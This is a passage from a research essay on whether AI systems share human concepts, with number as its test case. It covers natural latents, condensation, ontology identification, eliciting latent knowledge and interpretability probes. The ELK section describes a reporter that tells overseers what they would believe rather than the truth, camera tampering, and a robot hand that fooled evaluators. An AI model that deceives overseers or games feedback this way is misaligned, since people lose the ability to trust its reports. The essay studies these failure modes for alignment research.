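| Only a tally, with one notch per sheep | Yes | Yes |
| Which individual sheep passed | No | Yes |
| A noisy impression of how many | Yes | No |

If only a flock's morning and evening tallies are observable, the exact count is a natural latent. Anyone who can fully explain why the two tallies match must have a latent that determines the count, whatever its form. For flocks of fewer than a hundred, this could be a set of angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Knowing only that the flock has "about forty" animals is not enough, because a morning tally of 41 would still give more information about the evening tally.

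If each sheep is recognisable, the count no longer captures everything that the morning's sheep and the evening's have in common. Even if you already know that forty sheep will pass, seeing a particular ewe in the morning gives you reason to expect her in the evening. The natural latent is now the set of individuals, and the count is something you can compute from it. Translation is guaranteed only from the set to the count, and nothing ensures that anyone will do the computation. Some parents on Ponam Island had to stop and think before saying how many children they had, even though they knew every child and so had all the information they needed.

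Redundancy fails when a person has only a noisy impression of the number. In the bell-curve model of the approximate number system, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who looks at 8 animals gets a reading with a standard deviation of 1.2. Rounding that reading to the nearest whole number gives 8 only about 32% of the time, and the rounded readings from morning and evening match only about 23% of the time. The exact count still mediates, as long as the errors in the two looks are unrelated. But Bob could use the morning's reading, say 9.3, as his latent, and nobody could recover "exactly eight" from that.

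Coarser distinctions can be made reliably despite the noise. If flocks always have either about 8 animals or about 30, a single look is almost always enough to tell which. Anyone who can explain why the morning and evening impressions agree must therefore have a latent that separates small flocks from large ones. This fits the evidence from humans, among whom rough comparison of quantities is widespread but exact number isn't.

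Exact number can also be recovered if each observation combines enough looks. The average of 23 independent looks has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and rounding it gives 8 about 95% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping, such as treating a thousand rolls of a loaded die as two batches of five hundred. But if a person tends to overestimate, averaging won't remove that error. The person would also have to remember the readings precisely. Which concepts are natural therefore depends partly on how much information an observer can gather and remember before making a judgement.

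### Do people who count and people who don't meet the conditions?

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of what they will observe. People with and without a count list often disagree on those probabilities when the observations depend on exact quantities. Someone who has counted seven spools into a cup expects exactly seven to come out. The Pirahã adults who watched spools go into a cup seem only to have estimated how many there were, so they presumably spread their expectations over several numbers. The theorem then doesn't apply, so their lack of a concept that translates "exactly seven" isn't a counterexample to it.

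Agreement is easier when everything stays in view, as when the same community matched balloons to a visible row of spools. In that task, the row itself can serve as the mediator, as X₁ did for Bob. The row determines the count, but the person laying out balloons doesn't have to represent the count. So even when the theorem applies, the latent that determines the count may just be the visible scene.

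Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Anyone could easily share a division into morning and evening, but the tally also depends on what counts as one. If Alice cuts a notch for every animal and Bob cuts one for each ewe and her lambs together, their tallies are different observations, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

People and language models share even less, because a model reads about sheep but never sees them. They could still agree on the probabilities of text such as a shepherd's morning and evening records. A model that predicted the evening record as well as a careful reader would need an internal state from which the count could be worked out. Models that make arithmetic mistakes don't predict the record that well, and neither do careless readers.

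### Which description of the world?

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique two years before *Natural Latents*, and some of it concerns earlier theorems about what happens at infinite distances. They argued that a theory of everyday concepts has to work at moderate distances, because the speed of a gear matters to someone beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the newer theorem largely answers this objection, since it covers just two observations and states how much error to expect.

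Their objection about the choice of variables still applies. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. You can tell which side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. But if you describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, no information is redundant. The flock has the same problem. If we replace the two tallies, 40 and 40, with their sum and difference, 80 and 0, the difference is 0 whatever the size of the flock. The count is then no longer a natural latent, even though the new description contains the same information.

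Wentworth replied that causes act locally, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. On this view, variables that mix distant regions are unnatural, and how we describe each region internally makes no difference. The critics weren't convinced, because physicists do find the centre of mass a reasonable variable. For the flock, Wentworth has the better argument. Someone at the gate in the morning can observe the morning tally, but can only infer the sum or the difference by assuming that the same sheep will come back in the evening. It's less clear that time and place will always single out one division, especially for a language model, whose observations are words that can refer to any time or place.

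### A translation nobody can carry out

If Bob's latent determines Alice's, a rule exists for converting his into hers, but it may be impossible to use in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores a version of Alice's concept scrambled by such a function, he has all the information in it, but she still can't read it. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said it was the main thing he was working on.

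An embedding of numbers can contain information that is hard to read from it. Fu and colleagues' simplest embedding placed numbers on a line, where each number's position determines its last digit, but a linear probe can hardly recover that digit. A guarantee of translation in Wentworth and Lorell's sense would hold for this embedding but wouldn't help someone using the probe.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theorem about the form concepts take in a language model. It assumes that hidden concepts explain all the dependence between a text and the next token, which is a mediation condition. It also assumes that the text almost completely determines the concepts. For example, "seven sheep came home" determines the number of sheep, but "a few sheep came home" doesn't. This second assumption is half of redundancy, which would also require the next token to reveal the concepts. Under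 these assumptions, if the possible next tokens are varied enough, the model's vector for the text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. The theorem describes an idealised next-token predictor, so how closely it fits a real network has to be tested.

### From one summary to many concepts

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the mathematics picks out all the shared information without dividing it into separate concepts. If the observer at the gate sees both the tally and the colour of the flock's wool, the natural latent is the combination of the two, and the definition doesn't separate "forty" from "black".

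Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with this problem. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an imagined information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. A fact that helps answer two questions should go in one notebook with both tags, because if each question had its own copy, the clerk would fetch both copies whenever someone asked both questions. If the size of a flock tells you nothing about its colour, the best arrangement puts the count in one notebook, tagged with the two questions about tallies, and the colour in another, tagged with the two questions about wool.

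Eisenstat proved that if any two people organise the same information into notebooks nearly perfectly, their notebooks will approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Eisenstat's result gives more detail, but its guarantee is weaker because it applies to a concept together with the more general ones it builds on, not to each concept separately.

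The correspondence can be even looser. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, a position that moves up or down by one at each step. Two people could summarise the same walk by each recording the position at a different set of times. Their records would not match one for one, but a few entries from one would nearly determine any entry in the other. If concepts were related in this way, one person's concept would translate into a combination of the other's, as a word translates into a phrase.

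Condensation leaves other problems unsolved. Demski points out that a near-perfect arrangement doesn't always exist, and that the theory counts the work of fetching information but not of computing with it. Demski also prefers to treat the starting variables as questions someone wants answered, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. If one of the questions is "exactly how many sheep are there?", the count will be among the concepts, but a herder who only ever asks whether a particular ewe is missing could organise everything perfectly without the count. On this reading, the theory explains why people with the same questions share concepts, but not why they have those questions, which has to be explained by their way of life.

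### Convergence without a guarantee

The natural latent in the tally example is the size of one flock, which is a fact about some sheep. The number forty also applies to knocks, spools and years, which don't depend on one another in a way that calls for a common explanation. Even a complete theory of flocks would therefore not explain arithmetic. Chan, Lang and Jenner accordingly say that the work on natural abstractions doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts, though they allow that a mathematical pattern might become a natural abstraction if it appears often enough in nature.

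*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different reason to expect shared arithmetic: it saves effort. Once you know that 3 + 2 = 5, you don't need separate facts for apples, sheep and coins. The essay compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. On this view, minds come to share a concept when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and they may stop sharing it when the pressures change. Natural latents are one source of such convergence, but they don't determine which concepts a particular learner will use.

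In image classifiers, this agreement can be fragile. The essay describes networks that recognise apples as people do, but classify the apple as a toaster with high confidence after someone alters the picture in a way people barely notice. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture. To fool those networks, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise too, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. The new design brought the networks' categories closer to ours even though the pictures still showed the same things.

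The essay predicts that aliens who lived under the same physics would discover arithmetic. The Pirahã are a reason for caution, since they share our physics, senses and scale but did not develop exact number words. If different minds do converge on arithmetic, they seem to need some further pressure, such as having to keep records or settle debts. Language models face such pressure from the start, because they have to predict text full of prices, dates and sums, in which a number that is off by one is wrong.

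## What ontology identification can count on

Ontology identification requires one particular AI to have something in its model of the world that people can find and attach a goal to, whether or not every mind shares our concepts.

### A goal about diamonds

The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. A programmer could still be mistaken about what carbon ultimately consists of, or could know exactly what diamond is but not which parts of the AI's model represent it. Rewarding the AI for seeing diamonds wouldn't avoid the problem, because it could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

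Suppose programmers in 1900 build an AI that can only consider universes of indivisible atoms. They can then write a rule that counts the diamond in any universe the AI imagines. But experiments soon reveal quantum effects, and the AI has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is that a huge computer built from indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it's hard to predict what it would do.

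A person in the same position would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this rebinding, and says that nobody has proposed a general rule for it. Rebinding also raises questions that the old ontology couldn't express. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and physics doesn't settle whether a diamond made from it should count. Arbital compares this with how much to care about chimpanzees. Once we think of minds as having parts, we see that chimpanzees have some of the parts we value in people and lack others. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts would commit us to a moral view about chimpanzees.

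An AI could face the ontology identification problem long before it discovered new physics. It would probably use different concepts for different tasks, such as wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Telling it to ask its programmers when in doubt may not help, since it would have to identify the programmers in its new model.

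A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition in by hand, which would be hopeless for real values. An AI that had learned the word "programmer" from experience could use the same method to work out what it refers to under a new theory of physics. Language models do learn words from use, so this is a good reason not to picture them as the AI from 1900. But the commenter agrees that it is hard to make an AI care about things in the world, and learning what a word refers to doesn't achieve that.

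### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc (2011) proposed a way to rebind a goal automatically. Suppose an agent has a utility function U that scores every state in its old ontology. If a function φ converts each state in the new ontology into a state in the old one, the agent can score a new state by converting it and then applying U. In general, φ gives a probability for each old state, because a new state may not have a single counterpart.

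To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a function that converts old states into new ones, and adjusts the pair until each ontology can simulate the other. If the agent converts a state, predicts the result of an action in the other ontology and converts that result back, it should get roughly what it would have predicted directly. Both ontologies should also predict the same sensor readings. The method uses only the structure of the two ontologies and ignores the names of the states.

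De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best φ from ten runs of the search.

| Square in the new corridor | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
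|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the fifth square converts into the old right-hand end, so the agent goes there, as most people would want. If its goal had instead been to stand on the third square, it would go to the new fourth square, which scores 1 by the same table, while the new third square scores only about 0.5. This is right if the programmer meant "next to the right-hand end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". These are the same square in a four-square corridor, so nothing in the old ontology shows which was meant. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. Even an efficient version would have this problem, because the missing information is about what the programmer wanted.

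### Translators and imitators

An AI that learns its own ontology may not have states that people can list. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a vault that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that seem to end well. Some approved sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must have computed that this would happen, so the aim is to extract that information from it.

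The proposal is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the training data leaves out tampering too clever for them to detect. At least two reporters would fit this data perfectly:

- A direct translator works out the answer from the network's own model. If the network represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are in the room.
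- A human simulator takes only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The reporters disagree when the tampering fools people, which is when we most need the truth. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

The same thing can happen with a concept that the AI and its users share completely. Suppose a reporter has to report the number of sheep in a barn, and in every training case the camera shows them all. The translator counts the sheep in the network's model of the barn, and the imitator counts the sheep a viewer would see. If a plan would let 12 of 40 sheep out at the back while the camera shows an old recording, the translator's answer is 28 and the imitator's is 40. The answers differ because the two are counting different things, even though both use number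 words exactly as we do.

Similar concepts could still help by making the translator simpler. An imitator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the network's variables. If the network already keeps a count of sheep, that rule is short, and training that penalizes complexity should favour the translator. If the network represents the world as particles and fields, the rule could be longer than a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rule's length has no obvious upper limit as the network grows, whereas the imitator's size depends only on how complex human reasoning is.

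Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness, and it may also be possible to predict what people will believe before knowing what is true. For example, a robber might have already rigged the camera but plan to steal the diamond only if certain of not being noticed. A reporter penalized for slowness can then say that the diamond is safe as soon as it has established that people will think so.

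In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies, and said the centre could describe a case that would defeat every strategy it had thought of. The centre's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a proposal to compare two worlds that look identical on video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The imitator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Researchers still use the distinction, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites it in arguing that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

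### The argument from number

The research on number suggests an argument that the translator will usually be simple. It has five premises:

1. People who count converge on the same number concepts.
2. Models that learn from human text acquire these concepts.
3. Models use the concepts in their computations and don't merely store them.
4. The match survives as models become more capable and train on things other than human text.
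5. Number is representative of the concepts we want to use in goals, such as harm and consent.

If all five are true, a goal stated in human terms should have a definite counterpart inside an AI, in a form simple enough for people to find.

There is good evidence that people who count agree, at least about finite numbers. Sums have the same answers in every base, and speakers borrow one another's numerals without changing their arithmetic. Number words also keep similar relations to other words across languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. They found each word's nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations were similarly close in another. Words for numbers, time and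 close relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84, where 1 means the pattern is identical.

The exceptions mostly concern how languages use and build the words. "One" and "two" matched less well than other numerals, probably because some languages also use them as grammatical markers. Numerals from 50 up matched less well when languages build them differently. For example, the French word for 80 is literally "four twenties", though it means the same number as "eighty".

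Models seem to acquire exact number from text, since probes can read exact values from their embeddings. It's less clear that they acquire our rough sense of quantity. On an evenly spaced scale, people's rough impressions of quantity vary more as the quantity grows. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same pattern in three models by putting each of 26 numbers into five sentences and measuring how much its vector varied between them. The variation fell as the numbers grew in all 48 combinations of model and layer. Cacioli concludes that the models' representations of quantity share the geometry of human ones but not their noise.

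This overstates the difference, because constant noise on a logarithmic scale like the models' is enough to produce Weber's law. After Cacioli removed the general effect of each sentence's wording, the overall scatter was almost constant, falling by only about 6% between 1 and 1,000 in the instruction-trained Llama model, by the fitted trend. Along the direction of increasing size, it fell to about a quarter of its initial value. But this scatter is variation between five sentences, so it shows how much a number's vector depends on context, which isn't the same as noise. It's safest to conclude that models have exact number and a compressed scale, and that nobody has yet shown that they have the human kind of imprecision.

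The evidence that models use their number concepts varies by task. GPT-J and Llama use theirs to add, but other geometry researchers have found may be unused. The experiments tested only answers to questions. A model pursuing a goal such as "keep at least forty sheep in the barn" might instead rely on something like whether the barn looks full, and none of the interventions tested for that.

### Will the match last?

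There is very little evidence on whether the match survives further training. Cacioli compared one version of Llama before and after it was trained to follow instructions and found only a slight change in the scatter of its number vectors. That training still relies on human text, so the result is weak evidence about a model that learns mainly from simulations or trial and error.

We have reason to expect some concepts to last longer than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an AI that has learned to recognise dogs as well as we do may have no better way to recognise them than by the features we use. It also argues that theoretical and mathematical concepts will probably change, because better ones keep replacing them. Our fundamental physics is very different from that of the ancient Greeks, for example, though we have much the same concept of a dog.

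Number belongs partly in each group. Counting sheep is an everyday task, and an AI without exact number would get wrong answers about flocks, prices and dates. In mathematics, new number concepts have mostly extended the old ones. For example, 7 + 5 still equaled 12 after negative numbers and fractions were introduced. So finite counting will probably survive in any AI that has to deal with countable things, even if the AI adds concepts we don't have. But the AI's representation of numbers might still change so much that a reporter trained on an earlier version stops working. Some capable models already encode remainders after division by 7 and 9, which weaker models don't.

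Christiano and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the best predictive model has no counterpart to our concepts. They imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions about society from principles that never refer to what individual people want. They worry most about cases where the AI's model and ours differ in ways too messy to describe as one being a more detailed version of the other. The evidence from number gives some reason to think that at least some of our concepts will have counterparts, but it can't show that the ones we care about will.

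### Is number a typical concept?

Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that number is one of the least typical concepts. On the scale where number words scored up to 0.84, "food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "move" 0.14 and "branch" 0.12. The method doesn't find perfect agreement even within a language. English embeddings from two collections of text had an average score of 0.53, and "thirty" scored highest, at 0.98.

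Thompson and colleagues think number words match well across languages because they form a tightly organised system. Once a language has adopted base ten, the relation between its words for five and ten is fixed, whether those words are "five" and "ten" or "cinco" and "diez". Harm and consent don't belong to such a system. Knowing how "consent" relates to "permission" doesn't settle whether a patient who signed a form without reading it has consented. Cultures that were more alike in other ways also had more similar word meanings, which is worrying for anyone who wants a single definition of harm.

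Abstractness may be a further disadvantage. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) found that concrete concepts translate more faithfully than abstract ones. But Thompson and colleagues found no significant link with concreteness, and number words aren't very concrete. Organisation may therefore matter more than concreteness.

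Both studies measure the contexts in which words appear, and people could talk about harm in different contexts while agreeing about what is harmful. Low scores also don't imply that a model lacks the concept. A model trained on many languages may well learn several concepts of harm, one for each way people use the word. The difficulty would then be choosing between them. There is only one concept of "exactly seven", so finding it in a model wouldn't show that we could find the right concept of harm.

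The first three premises are therefore fairly strong for finite number, the fourth is plausible for counting but almost untested, and the fifth is probably false. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that if a goal depends on quantities, such as doses, deadlines or numbers of people, the AI is unlikely to misunderstand the quantities themselves.

### The AI as the one who can count

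Pessimists can draw the opposite lesson from the same research. People who can count live in the same world as people who can't, yet have concepts that the others lack. A sufficiently capable AI might likewise have concepts that we lack.

Suppose a trader who counts agrees to give a herder who doesn't "as many sheep as last year", which was 40, and brings 38. Even if the herder could see both flocks side by side and had a Weber fraction of 0.15, the error formula gives only about a 60% chance of correctly picking the smaller one, compared with 50% for guessing. The trader can bring two fewer sheep each year and, as far as the herder can tell, keep the agreement. An AI with finer concepts than ours could similarly satisfy our description of a goal while changing things the description doesn't capture.

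The trader can still understand the herder's concept. Anyone who knows that there are exactly 40 sheep also knows that there are about 40, more than 30 and fewer than 80. But knowing that there are about 40 isn't enough to work out the exact number, which could also be 39 or 41. If an AI's concepts refine ours in this way, it can work out everything we mean, even though we can't fully understand its ontology. A person could then still give the AI a goal, just as the herder can ask for "about forty sheep" without being able to count.

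This asymmetry is encouraging, but it only holds when one ontology is a finer version of the other, and a more capable model isn't always more detailed about the things we care about. For example, a wool merchant's model might predict the weight of a flock's fleeces to the gram without representing the number of sheep. The model would be more precise than the herder's impression, but nobody could recover the number of sheep from it, because a few heavy fleeces can weigh as much as many light ones.

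An AI that predicts human speech well needs enough information to work out what people would say about a flock, so it is guaranteed to have what the imitator requires. The herder should not want the imitator, because a herder who asks for about forty sheep wants the animals, not merely the impression of forty.

New number concepts may also change what people think is fair. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues, in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks*, told Tsimane' children about two children who had picked bananas. One had worked hard and brought back 18, and the other had brought back 4. The participants then divided four or ten paper cookies between them. Of the 23 who could count, 6 divided the cookies equally and the rest gave more to the harder worker. Of the 33 who couldn't count, 19 divided them equally. (These are the totals of the figures for the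 two set sizes. The paper's overall figures for the children who couldn't count appear to be swapped.)

The ability to count predicted the children's choices better than age or schooling did, though something else that goes with counting could explain this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think the children who couldn't count also understood merit, but had trouble turning a difference in effort into a difference in cookies. If so, someone who built a machine to divide things "fairly" by copying these children's choices would mistake a limit in their arithmetic for one of their values. An AI with better concepts might identify what we would choose without such limits, but it might also wrongly attribute something we value to those limits.

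### From containing a concept to pursuing it

An ontology can determine where all the valuable things are without making anyone care about them. Arbital suggests that this happens to people who despair on learning that the world consists of atoms. A complete list of atoms would determine where every person is, but our feelings respond to the way our brains normally represent people, not to such a list. Similarly, to give an AI a goal based on one of its concepts, we have to connect that concept to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

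Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when an AI's concepts are good enough to infer what people value from their feedback. They treat an outcome's value to a person as a sum over features:

value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

Each λ is the extent to which a feature is present, and each R is how much the person likes that feature. The person can respond only to what they believe is present. In an earlier experiment, evaluators approved of a robot hand that seemed on video to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If the AI's designers know that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping.

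In the barn, let R₁ be the value of each sheep that is present and R₂ the value of each sheep that shows on camera. In every training case, the person believes that the number of sheep present equals the number on camera. A scene with 40 sheep is then worth 40 × (R₁ + R₂), so feedback reveals only the sum of R₁ and R₂. Someone who cares only about real sheep will give the same feedback as someone who cares only about the picture. Telling them apart requires at least one training scene in which the person knows that some sheep are hidden. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about what they see cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

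Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré also ask when an AI's features can replace them. They can if a linear map converts the AI's features into the human ones in a way that fits people's beliefs about what they see. How the AI represents number therefore matters. Suppose two heirs want a flock that will divide equally between them. If the AI represents only the size of the flock, n, that number determines whether the flock will divide equally, but no linear function of n separates even numbers from odd ones. If the AI also has the Fourier feature cos(πn), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, then ½ + ½cos(πn) is 1 when the flock will divide equally and 0 when it won't.

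A concept that an AI model contains is therefore usable as a goal only if it is in a form the method can read and people have judged cases that distinguish it from rival concepts. A guarantee that natural latents translate would help with neither requirement, because it would establish only that a translation exists. The second requirement is the harder one to meet for a very capable AI, which may find rival concepts that nobody has thought to test.

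### How many even numbers are there?

Sometimes no further judgement about familiar cases can separate two rival concepts, and this is true even of exact number and some of its rivals. Two collections have the same number if we can pair off their members with nothing left over, as the host did with plates and guests. We also expect a whole to have more members than any part that leaves something out. For finite collections, these rules never conflict. If one sheep leaves a flock of 40, the flock gets smaller, and we can't pair off the remaining 39 with the original 40.

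The rules conflict for infinite collections. You can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and every whole number n with the even number 2n. Nothing is left over on either side, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But the even numbers leave out the odd numbers, so there should be fewer even numbers than whole numbers.

Mathematicians who agreed about every finite sum disagreed about how to compare the sizes of infinite collections. Galileo noticed that the square numbers can be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers, and concluded that "more" and "fewer" don't apply to infinite collections. In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano kept the rule that a whole is larger than any of its parts, while Georg Cantor kept the rule that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired one-to-one. Most mathematicians now follow Cantor, but Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size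 of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, asks whether this outcome was inevitable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* describes a consistent alternative, which extends finite counting by sorting a collection into numbered containers and keeping a running total. If each whole number goes into the container with its own label, the totals run 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on for all the whole numbers, and 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on for the even numbers. The even numbers' total is always smaller, so by this method there are fewer of them. The drawback is that the answer depends on the sorting. If 2 goes into the first container, 4 into the second and 6 into the third, the even numbers' totals also run 1, 2, 3, 4.

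An AI could have the goal of maximising the number of diamonds in a universe with infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with one diamond. If it compares numbers by pairing, destroying the diamonds on all the odd-numbered planets would not lower the number, because the remaining diamonds still pair off with the originals. Making a million more would not raise it either. An AI that follows the rule about wholes and parts would protect every diamond and make as many new ones as it could. The two AIs would give the same answer to every question about a finite number of diamonds, so a programmer could not tell from finite examples which one they had built.

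This problem affects even an AI that can only change a finite region. If the universe already contains infinitely many diamonds, an AI that compares totals by pairing has no reason to do anything, even in its own region. The programmer could tell it to count only the diamonds it adds or removes, which would restore the ordinary behaviour. That repair is sensible, but it replaces the original goal with one the AI couldn't have derived from the word "number".

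A better translator wouldn't help, because there may be no fact about which rule people meant before they considered infinite collections. The Alignment Research Center limits its problem to questions with unambiguous answers that the model knows. That is reasonable for a reporter, which can say that a question is ambiguous, but an agent still has to choose a plan. It could prefer any plan that is at least as good under both rules and better under one, so it would leave the diamonds on the odd-numbered planets alone. But if it had to choose between keeping only those diamonds and keeping only the ones on the even-numbered planets, this policy wouldn't favor either option, because pairing makes the two collections equal and neither is part of the other.

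## What interpretability can count on

People who aren't sure which goal an AI has learned might try to find out by reading its activations. To do this they have to recognise its concepts, and they usually start from their own. For example, a researcher can label a model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 as odd or even and train a probe to separate them. If the probe also works on numbers left out of its training, the activations contain information about whether a number is odd or even, but the researcher still doesn't know what else they contain.

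### Finding what we have words for

Suppose a toy model stores each number as a vector with two entries. The first is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and the second sorts numbers in a way nobody has a word for. A probe for "even" will be right every time, and it still would be if the model had a thousand more entries like the second. Successful probes can therefore show that a model has many of our concepts, but not that these make up most of what it has.

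*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this bias affects most of the field. Probes need labelled examples, and methods that contrast two sets of activations need someone to choose the sets. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it by whether people can name what it finds. The paper compares this to the question, attributed to Enrico Fermi, of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts like refusal, sentiment and truth. They may find these concepts because they look for them, though models that learn from human writing should also pick up many human categories.

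Xu and colleagues started from human words. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects, and with enough examples it supplied the right word 89% of the time. When people were asked to pick the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the model's concepts of objects resemble ours. But people had a word for every object in the test, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a category that people have no word for.

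Some of the research on number depends less on labels. Researchers used a Fourier transform to find, without labelling remainders, that number vectors repeat every two, five or ten numbers. But they had to put the vectors in counting order first, and the method only finds patterns that repeat. If a model had a concept of "numbers that are telephone area codes", a Fourier transform would probably miss it, because area codes don't come at regular intervals.

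Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that every method makes assumptions like these. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It needs no labels, but it assumes that few concepts are active at once and that each lies along a straight line. Numbers represented on a circle don't fit the second assumption.

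### Four requirements for a label

The studies of number suggest that a label such as "even" needs four kinds of support. A simple probe must detect the property, the result must hold up under controls, the model must use the property, and the label must remain accurate in other contexts.

Controls rule out other explanations for a probe's success. Researchers can repeat the analysis where the concept can't be present, for instance after shuffling the numbers. They can also test the probe on cases where the competing explanations predict different results. A probe that seems to detect size but actually detects the number of digits will fail to tell 12 from 98. A pattern of periodic spikes isn't enough evidence on its own, since even word counts can produce one.

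To test whether a model uses a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation. Removing information about the property should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. It should also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. If part of the activation for 7 represents "odd", replacing that part with the corresponding part for 8 should make the model treat 7 as even. The mistake has to be the one we would expect from the label, because random damage also causes mistakes. For example, the model should still say that 7 is more than 5.

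In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels hold in a new context. They trained probes on a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, using positions that experts had labelled with six strategic ideas. One was the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. They then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order.

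Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% in Chess960 with the best type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues describe the general fall as 10–20%, but their results for that type of probe show falls of 4 to 11 percentage points across the six ideas. The network plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level, so it may be worse at recognising these ideas there. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did worse than those trained on ordinary chess, but they had just 40 positions for each idea, which may have been too few.

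Lomasov and colleagues also found that probe accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the network's early layers to 50–65% by the fifteenth of its 18 layers. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". But failing to detect a human concept with a probe doesn't show that the layer contains an alien one. The late layers produce the network's move, and may have dropped information that is no longer needed for that. Similarly, once a model comparing 8 and 5 has computed that 8 is larger, it no longer has to represent the fact that 8 is even.

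### Does Llama represent magnitude?

Several studies of number used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or its close successor, Llama 3.1. Researchers can use their results to test the claim that "this model represents magnitude".

| Requirement | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Logarithmic spacing accounts for 83–88% of the variation in distances between number vectors in the best layers | The direction along which the activations vary most barely puts the numbers in order |
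| Controlled | Size accounts for much more of the variation than the number of digits does | A probe for numerical distance also picks up differences in spelling |
| Used | In layer 5, a push along the size direction affects comparisons about four times as much as a random push | The average effect is under 3 percentage points, and almost nothing specific to size remains in layer 23 |
| Stable | Durations and distances have a similar geometry | The model compares durations and distances no better than chance, though mixed units may be to blame |

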